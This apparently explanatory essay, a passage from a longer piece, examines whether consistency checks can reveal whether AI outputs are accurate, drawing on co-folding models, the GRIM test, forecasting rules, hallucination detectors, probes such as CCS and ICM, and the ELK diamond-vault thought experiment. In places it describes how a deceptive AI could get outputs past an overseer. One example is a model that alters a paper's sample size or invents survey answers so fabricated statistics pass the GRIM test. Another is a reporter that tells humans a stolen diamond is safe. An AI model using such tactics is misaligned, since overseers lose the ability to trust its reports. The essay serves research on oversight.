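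Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They made three altered versions of the enzyme, each replacing the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold the ATP in place. The second used bulky phenylalanine, which filled the pocket where the ATP binds. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound.

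| Pocket | Predictions of the four models | Simulated chance that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | All close to the experimental pose | 61% |
| Contacts removed | ATP in much the same pose | 42% |
| Pocket filled | ATP entirely inside for two models, partly displaced for the others | 0% |
| Properties reversed | ATP still in the pocket | 0% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that the models rely on remembered patterns. The glycine result is weaker evidence, although the models' predictions barely changed there either. In the simulation, ATP often stayed in the emptied pocket because it could still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocked it. An overseer who assumed ATP had to leave would have counted a defensible prediction as an error.

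The same problem affects another of the study's tests, in which the researchers attached methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time to weaken its binding. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first group was added, which Masters and colleagues call the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time. With two groups, it was bound 6% of the time.

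To see how common the problem is, the researchers altered the pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each type of alteration, more than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly in the intact protein stayed in the same pose. The problem persisted in predictions with a confidence score above 80. Among these, AlphaFold 3 put 78% of ligands within 2 Å of the experimental pose when the pocket was intact, and between 42% and 52% when it was altered.

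Masters and colleagues suspect that the inputs are part of the cause. Co-folding models receive the protein's sequence and a list of related proteins from a database. Changing 11 amino acids leaves most of the sequence unchanged, so a database search probably returns the same related proteins, and the model receives nearly the same input as before.

Some of the altered structures contained obvious clashes, which PoseBusters would catch, but others looked normal. In one test, the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the pocket should have repelled. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved the ligand, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out only when the charge was highest. None of these predictions had clashes or distorted bonds, but in the simulations the altered ATP never stayed bound. PoseBusters does not test how the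 charges on the ligand and the pocket interact, so it could pass a pose that the simulations rule out.

Later work suggests that the models combine physics with memorization. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduced a way to sample shapes that Boltz-2 rarely generates. Some matched shape changes that real proteins undergo, including one that was unlike the closest examples in the training data. But the model gave too much weight to shapes resembling the crystal structures it was trained on. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (2025) found that AlphaFold 3 put 94% of the ligands in the right area of an enzyme's pocket, compared with 83% for a classic docking program, and that the models could often reproduce the poses of ligands unlike those in their training data. This doesn't contradict Masters and colleagues, because the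 study varied the ligand but kept the pocket the same, which would have given an advantage to a model that had memorized the pocket.

### Averages that cannot occur

Arithmetic can supply a stricter rule than chemistry. If n people each answer a question with a whole number, such as a rating from 1 to 7, the total is also a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/n. With 20 people, it must be a multiple of 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 is impossible because it would need a total of 69.4. The nearest possible means are 3.45, from a total of 69, and 3.50, from a total of 70.

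*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) turned this into a check on published research. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Papers usually round means to two decimal places, so the test checks whether any whole-number total, divided by the sample size, rounds to the reported mean. With 19 people, for example, a mean of 3.47 is possible because 66/19 is 3.4737.

The test works best on small samples. A mean from 20 people can have only 20 of the 100 two-digit endings. Someone who invented the digits at random would pass one time in five, and would get five independent means past the test about once in 3,000 attempts. With 50 people, half of all endings are possible. With 100 or more, every ending is possible, so the test can't detect any errors in means reported to two decimal places.

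The same reasoning extends to standard deviations. Suppose the 20 answers add up to 69. The sum of their squares must also be odd, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. If the squares sum to 261, the standard deviation is 1.10, and if they sum to 263, it is 1.15. A paper that reports a mean of 3.45 and a standard deviation of 1.12 would need the squares to sum to 262, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

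Brown and Heathers collected 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. They could apply the test to 71 of them, of which 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine, all of which had at least one reporting problem.

An impossible mean isn't proof of fraud. It may come from a typing error, or a few people may have skipped the question, leaving fewer answers than the paper states. The test can also raise false alarms on the wrong kind of data. If a researcher recorded ages in months, for example, the mean in years can fall between the steps that whole-year ages permit. A score that averages several questions also has finer steps. If 20 people each answer three questions, a total of 208 across the 60 answers gives a mean of 3.47.

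### Exact rules and fixed facts

When its assumptions hold, the GRIM test needs no tolerance beyond rounding. PoseBusters has to allow for errors in experimental structures and for the flexibility of real molecules, so it also lets through some wrong bonds. Both tests take very little computing. The simulations that Masters and colleagues used can rule out poses that PoseBusters accepts, but they take far more computing and are approximate. In those simulations, ATP was unbound 39% of the time even in the intact pocket.

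The overseer also needs a fact that the generator can't change. An atom has the same radius whatever structure a model predicts. But a language model that has written a whole paper could make the mean of 3.47 possible by reporting 19 survey participants instead of 20. The test then only compares one reported number with another. If the overseer gets the number of participants from the survey's own records, changing it in the paper won't make the mean pass the test.

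Even with a fixed sample size, the GRIM test can't show whether the survey took place. A language model that wrote down plausible means without any data would probably fail the test eventually. But if it invented 20 individual answers and calculated the mean and standard deviation from them, every number in the table would be arithmetically possible and pass.

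## How far consistency tracks accuracy

How much an overseer learns from a passed check depends on how often wrong answers pass it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and the check is sound, so all 800 correct outputs pass. The table shows the result for three different pass rates among the wrong outputs:

| Wrong outputs that pass | Total outputs that pass | Wrong ones among them | Chance that a passed output is wrong |
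|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 802 | 2 | 0.25% |
| 25% | 850 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 980 | 180 | 18% |

If 20% of a generator's outputs are wrong, a check that stops 99% of the wrong ones makes a passed output very reliable. But if the generator has learned to get 90% of its wrong outputs past the check, a passed output is barely more reliable than an unchecked one.

An overseer without ground truth sees only how many outputs pass. A pass rate of 98% could come from the last row, where nearly one in five passed outputs is wrong. It could also come from a model that is wrong 2% of the time and fails the check whenever it is wrong, so that every passed output is correct. To tell these situations apart, the overseer needs to count how many wrong outputs pass on known cases, which are inputs whose correct answers come from an independent source.

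In practice, some correct outputs fail too. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, w the share of wrong outputs that pass, and c the share of correct outputs that pass. Then

chance that a passed output is wrong = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·c)

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) provide real values for all three in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They also asked altered versions of the questions, for example with the wording changed, the text translated or the options shuffled. An answer passed if its agreement with the answers to the altered versions was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were wrong in 8.7% of 23,170 cases. About 60% of the wrong answers passed, as did 93% of the correct ones, so 5.8% of the answers that passed were wrong. Of the answers that failed, 34% were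 wrong, so a failure is a useful warning even though most of the answers that failed were correct.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions that had resolved since the models' training data ended, 242 from forecasting sites and 1,000 from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

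For each of the ten rules, the researchers calculated the correlation across forecasters between the average violation and the average Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with smaller violations tended to be more accurate. The columns use the arbitrage and frequentist metrics described earlier, and the rules run from the highest to the lowest correlation in the first column:

| Rule | Arbitrage, sites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, sites | Frequentist, news |
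|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
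| All rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Under the arbitrage metric, consistency on Cond, the rule for conditional probabilities, has a correlation with accuracy of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For Negation, the correlation is 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that obeyed the rule better tended to be slightly less accurate.

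These numbers come from few forecasters. The researchers tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Even with twelve unrelated forecasters, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.58 or below −0.58 about one time in twenty. Several of these forecasters were the same model with different instructions, so the real uncertainty is larger. The −0.36 correlation for negation is therefore no reason to think consistency makes forecasts worse. The result for Cond is more convincing because it is high in all four columns, although all four use the same forecasters.

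Stronger models may also be better at both consistency and forecasting. To test this, Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. If the ability that MMLU measures were the only link between consistency and accuracy, the correlation for Cond could exceed these figures only by chance, and it is well above both. Another ability, such as skill in reasoning about probabilities, could still explain the link. MMLU is also a rough measure here, because the researchers could only approximately match its published scores to their forecasters.

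A correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters can help an overseer choose between two forecasters, but it does not show which of one forecaster's answers are right. It was also measured on models that were not optimized to follow these consistency rules. A later section explains what happens when models are optimized to follow them.

### Why some rules reveal more than others

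A model can pass the negation check with very little knowledge. It only has to identify the second question as the opposite of the first and subtract its first answer from 100%, however inaccurate that answer is.

Cond is harder to satisfy in this way. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% chance of a strike at a port and an 80% chance that shipping prices will rise if there is a strike. It must then put the chance of both at 16%. A model that bases its answer to the combined question on how plausible the story sounds might give 40% and fail. To pass regularly, a model must relate the two events consistently across three separate questions. This may be why Cond tracks accuracy better, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

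The number of questions can't be the whole reason, because AndOr links four forecasts and hardly tracks accuracy. It also matters which bad forecasters a rule catches. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules: Negation, Paraphrase, Consequence, AndOr, And, Or and ExpEvidence. The exceptions are But, which would require 50% to equal 50% + 50%, and the two rules for conditional probabilities, Cond and CondCond.

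Under the arbitrage metric, those three rules have the highest correlations on news questions. A weak model that stays near 50% when it is unsure will violate them and satisfy most of the others. The pattern has exceptions. The But rule has a correlation of only 0.20 on questions from forecasting sites, and the And rule correlates well with accuracy even though the constant forecaster passes it.

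The negation check is still worth including because only it catches a forecaster who answers 0% to everything. Those answers satisfy the formulas for the other nine rules, including Cond, because both sides are always zero. They fail the negation check because the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to zero instead of one.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers have developed two well-known versions to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

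Manakul, Liusie and Gales published SelfCheckGPT in 2023. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the model writes a main response at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, then several more at temperature 1. The method splits the main response into sentences and compares each one with all the other responses. It can measure how similar the wording is, use a second model to estimate whether the other responses contradict the sentence, or ask a model whether the sentence holds. If the main response gives a scientist's birthplace as Lyon but the others name four different towns, that sentence gets a high risk score. The method also combines the sentence scores into a score for the whole response.

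Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, looks at the spread of meanings. The model answers a question several times, and a second model groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as the same answer. If pₖ is the share of probability in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened and weights the answers equally. If all ten answers are 1931, the entropy is 0. If five are 1931, three are 1934 and two are 1928, it is about 1.03. Ten different years would give the maximum, 2.30. Grouping by meaning matters because a model can word a correct answer in many ways, and a measure based on wording would count that variety as uncertainty.

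Both methods need several responses per question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduced a way to estimate semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer responses on average for the same performance.

### How well agreement detects errors

Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

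Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five extra responses per question for the methods that need them. These are the average results for question answering:

| Model | SelfCheckGPT, contradiction | SelfCheckGPT, similarity | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.729 | 0.625 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.660 | 0.712 |
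| Qwen3 8B | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.590 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.629 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.672 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a response's words were under the model that generated it. It needs only one response per question, yet it did at least as well as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on all four models. The order changed on other tasks. In mathematics, for example, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.81 on Llama 3.1 8B, ahead of perplexity at 0.78.

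Semantic entropy did better in other evaluations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports average scores of 0.76 and 0.71 for two models on three sets of questions, using ten responses per question. The second model's average was 0.78 when the researchers marked answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, but fell to 0.71 when a language model judged whether they were correct. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as semantic entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.75 and 0.88 for four small models on trivia questions.

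Agreement tracks accuracy better on mathematics problems with one definite answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked models each problem eight times. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, agreement had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 for two Qwen3 models. On four other benchmarks together, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89.

One reason is that two independent mistakes in a calculation rarely give the same wrong number, while two wrong guesses among four options often match. Althoubi found that when Qwen3 models gave two wrong answers to the same problem, the answers matched 10% to 26% of the time on AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers. The figure was 61% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

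### Unstable guesses and stable errors

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary. If the model has not learned when a bridge opened, it will probably give several different years, which shows that it is guessing. But if it has firmly learned a wrong date, it will give that date every time. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes this distinction for SelfCheckGPT, which is suited to detecting arbitrary errors but misses the ones that a model reliably repeats.

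Suppose a model gives a wrong answer and the overseer asks the same question four more times. If the model gives that answer 30% of the time, the chance that all four repeats match it is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, the chance is 96%. Now suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and that the model repeats half of these errors 30% of the time and the other half every time. If correct answers always pass the check, about 11% of the answers that pass are wrong. Asking fifty more times would still leave this figure at about 11%, because the model always repeats the second half of the errors.

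Phillips and colleagues found such a floor in practice. They let a model answer only when its entropy was below a set limit, and tried to reduce its error rate by lowering that limit. With one model on biomedical questions, they could not get the error rate down to 15% unless the model declined nearly every question. Some of its false answers had almost no entropy, so no limit could separate them from the correct ones. Adding a classifier trained on the model's internal signals lowered the floor, but training it required questions with known answers.

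Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since an error that never varies has no entropy, while some correct answers do vary. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may therefore be ones that repeated sampling can't detect.

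In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked GPT-5 each of 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test five times and took the most common answer. Ku considers the gain negligible, but it corrected 18 of the roughly 28 errors in GPT-5's first answers. When models still got a question wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

High agreement can also be almost useless as a sign of accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often, but its agreement was a better sign of accuracy.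 When it reasoned step by step, its error rate was 42% overall and 28% where agreement was high. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, which would make the models look less accurate than they were.

Part of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them in 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same in content only 35% of the time. An overseer who changes the order between repeats would notice that. But Zhang and colleagues included shuffled options among their changes, and most of the wrong answers still passed. Requiring perfect agreement instead of 0.8 only reduced the share of all answers that were wrong but passed from 5.2% to 5.1%.

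Reasoning before answering also makes errors more alike. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On MATH-500, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning on. Agreement remained a good signal of correctness, but its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94 on MATH-500 and from 0.89 to 0.83 on the other benchmarks.

Wrong answers can be consistent even when the answer is a number. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of the wrong answers passed the consistency check on questions that required a calculation from a financial table, compared with 48% on the easiest multiple-choice exam. If a model takes the same wrong figure from the table each time, it will reach the same wrong result.

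A second model can expose some stable errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But two models' errors are not independent. Zhang and colleagues examined 4,264 pairings of a question with one kind of alteration. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of them, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

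## Why false answers can also be consistent

A model that repeats the same wrong answer passes any check that only compares its answers with each other. Adding more constraints would catch some of these errors, but false answers can still satisfy all of them. A simple problem from computer science shows why, because we can work out exactly which answers a constraint allows.

### The wrong function that passes every test

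The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. Suppose a program f should return the parity of certain bits of its input. We can add two inputs x and y bit by bit, modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If the program is correct, then for every x and y

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) (modulo 2)

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this rule into a test. The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and rejects the program if the outputs don't satisfy the equation. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) shows that the functions that satisfy the equation everywhere are exactly those that compute the parity of some fixed set of bits.

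A program that passes many rounds is therefore probably close to some parity function. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, shows that the chance of failing a round is at least the share of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest parity function. If that share is 10%, the program passes 50 rounds at most about 0.5% of the time.

But the nearest parity function may be the wrong one. Suppose the program should return the parity of bits 1 and 3, and instead returns the parity of bits 1 and 2. One round of the test might look like this:

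| Input | Program's output (bits 1 and 2) | Correct output (bits 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 110 | 0 | 1 |
| y = 011 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y = 101 | 1 | 0 |

The program passes because 0 + 1 = 1, although two of its three outputs are wrong. It will pass all other rounds too, since the rule holds for the parity of any fixed set of bits. Yet it is wrong whenever bits 2 and 3 differ, which happens for half of all inputs. With 20-bit inputs there are about a million parity functions, and the test accepts all of them.

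### What a few known cases add

Suppose the overseer also has the correct answers for ten random inputs. The program that uses bits 1 and 2 has a 50% chance of getting each one right, so the chance that it gets at least one wrong, and is caught, is 1023/1024. The same is true of every other wrong parity function, because any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

Ten known cases would be a much weaker check without the linearity test, because a program that is wrong on a scattered 10% of inputs gets all ten right 35% of the time. The linearity test is good at catching that program, but only the known cases can catch one that computes the wrong parity. A program that matches a wrong parity function on at least 90% of inputs is wrong on at least 40% of them, so it gets ten random cases right at most 0.6% of the time. A program that passes 50 rounds of the linearity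 test and ten known cases is therefore very probably right on more than 90% of inputs.

This only works if the known cases are random. An overseer who knows the answers only for inputs where bits 2 and 3 are equal will never detect that the program is wrong, however many answers they know.

### Using a program to correct and check itself

The structure of parity also lets us repair a program that is mostly right. Suppose f agrees with the correct parity function on 90% of inputs. To find the answer for x, we pick a random input r and calculate f(x + r) + f(r). The two copies of r cancel, so if both outputs are right, the sum is the correct answer for x. Since r and x + r are each random inputs, the chance that either output is wrong is at most 20%, even if f always fails on x. If we repeat this with 21 random choices of r and take the majority answer, we will be wrong less than one time in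 1,000.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to combine such a corrector with a test, so that users first establish that a program is good enough to correct. However, the corrector moves the program towards the nearest parity function, even if that is the wrong function. If a program usually returns the parity of bits 1 and 2, the corrector will make it do so almost every time.

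Blum's program checkers, mentioned earlier, test a single output by running the same program on related inputs. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) apply this to testing whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program answers that they are different. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its names, and runs the program to check whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program always identifies the checker's pick. If they are identical, the shuffled network does not reveal which one was picked, so the program misidentifies the pick half the time. A false answer passes ten rounds with probability 1/1024.

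The checker can mark these replies because it did the shuffling, which produces cases with known answers. It doesn't have to solve the original problem.

In other problems, a rule connects hard cases to easy ones. Any 20-bit input is a sum of inputs that contain a single 1, so an overseer who knows the correct parity for those 20 inputs can calculate it for the other million.

All these methods need a rule that holds exactly, and most also need a way to turn any input into random inputs with related answers. Ordinary questions can rarely be transformed this way. We can't add a random question to one about landing on Mars and get a third question whose answer is the sum of the first two answers. The laws of probability are exact, but they connect the Mars question to closely related ones, such as its negation, and a model that gets the Mars question wrong will probably get those wrong too.

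### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model's answers may differ from what it has learned, for instance when it repeats a popular misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore applied a consistency rule to the model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally. They argued that truth has a consistent structure that few other features in a model are likely to share. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for that structure without labelled answers.

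For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the model's activations for both, and subtract the average for each group so that the last word itself doesn't dominate. They then train a probe, which combines the activations into a number between 0 and 1. If p₊ is its value for the "Yes" text and p₋ its value for the "No" text, training minimises the average of

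[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first part makes the two values sum to one. The second part rules out a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.05, two values of 0.5 score 0.25, and values of 1 and 0 score 0, the ideal.

Swapping all the "Yes" and "No" values leaves the score unchanged, so even if CCS separates true answers from false ones, the score doesn't show which are which. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever of the two labelings was right more than half the time, which requires knowing at least a few of the answers.

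*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can get a perfect score. Suppose a probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if the question has an even number of letters, and does the opposite if the number is odd. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" both have 14 letters, so the probe answers yes to both. For every question, one value is 1 and the other is 0, so they sum to one with no uncertainty, and the probe gets the perfect score of 0.

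They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that reversing any probe's answers to any chosen questions leaves the score unchanged. These proofs show that bad probes exist, but not that training will find them. For example, a probe that only takes a weighted sum of activations may be unable to count letters.

Their experiments tested what training finds in practice, using movie reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, CCS could usually tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

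They got a similar result with a more natural distraction, a sentence giving a character named Alice's opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers as Alice for texts about companies, but remained fairly accurate on everything else.

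CCS also made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use consistency. This suggests that the consistency rule contributed little to the results, and that CCS mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove distracting features by grouping similar activations and subtracting each group's average separately. This can help with a feature like the added words, but the most prominent feature that remains may not be the truth either.

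Adding more rules of logic should eliminate some of these features. A probe that counts letters would soon break the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it guarantees. But Farquhar and colleagues expect that features representing other people's beliefs would still pass. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and many of those beliefs fit together about as well as true ones do.

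### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and gives the labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(each label given all the others) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to a label given the other claims and their labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction could be two different answers to the same problem, both labelled true.

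One example has four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other two are that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logic requires only that exactly one claim in each pair be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that favours honesty and correct code scores highest, because both choices fit what the model has learned about the word "harmless", and each makes the other easier to predict.

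Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes one at a time, fixing any contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also keeps some that lower it, mostly early on, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

They compared the results with CCS and with training on labels from outside the model:

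| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The outside labels were correct answers, except on the third task, where they were individual people's judgements. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so on that task ICM brought out an ability that human labels would not have. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

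ICM can only find concepts that are already salient in the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and had the model judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model links a good poem to the sun. The labels it chose could be consistent with one another and still be unrelated to the invented preference.

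### Where the information comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model. The most coherent set is therefore the one that can be encoded in the fewest bits using the model. In this theory, the supervision comes from pretraining, where the model learned which answers tend to go together.

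They illustrate coherence with an example about sauces. In a simplified version, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, at 30% against 17.5% for mustard with ketchup. But 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, so someone guessing a stranger's habits would get more individual answers right on average with mustard and ketchup. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the most coherent answers aren't always the most accurate.

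The guarantee also requires some labelled answers and depends on how probable the truth is under the pretrained model. With 10,000 labelled answers, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 80%, with 95% confidence, if the model needs 100 bits to describe the full set of correct answers. If it needs 1,000 bits, the guarantee falls to 37%. A model that assigns a popular falsehood a higher probability than the truth would need more bits to describe the truth, so its guarantee would be weaker.

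*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, making a model's answers more consistent reduces its expected error. For example, if a model forecasts 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, the nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. Whatever the true chances are, this correction reduces the total squared error by exactly 0.005, the squared distance between the two pairs. The reduction depends only on how inconsistent the forecasts were, so this method can't improve forecasts that are already consistent, however wrong they are.

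Evaluations of these methods may also have been too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several related methods on data with the kinds of problems they expect in real use. Instead of ICM, they used a substitute that needs less compute, in which a model labels some examples and then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels as a guide. An earlier comparison had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

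When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because the models attend less to these features. When the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

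The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, they scored the opinions roughly as confidently as the maths, although an opinion such as "taxes should be lower" has no correct label. Adding much easier questions with labelled answers helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to compare with.

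### Answering as a human observer would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a more worrying kind of consistent falsehood. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of them would let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it stays in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its calculations. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

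The designers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of events into answers that people understand. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. The designers can only train the reporter on situations they understand, and both kinds of reporter give the same answers in those situations. Their answers differ after a hidden theft, when the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

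Questioning the human simulator about the door, the alarm and the pedestal wouldn't help much, because all its answers come from the single picture of the world that an observer would form from the video. The simulator resembles the program that uses bits 1 and 2, which is wrong but applies the same rule to every input. The situations that people can label are like the inputs where bits 2 and 3 are equal.

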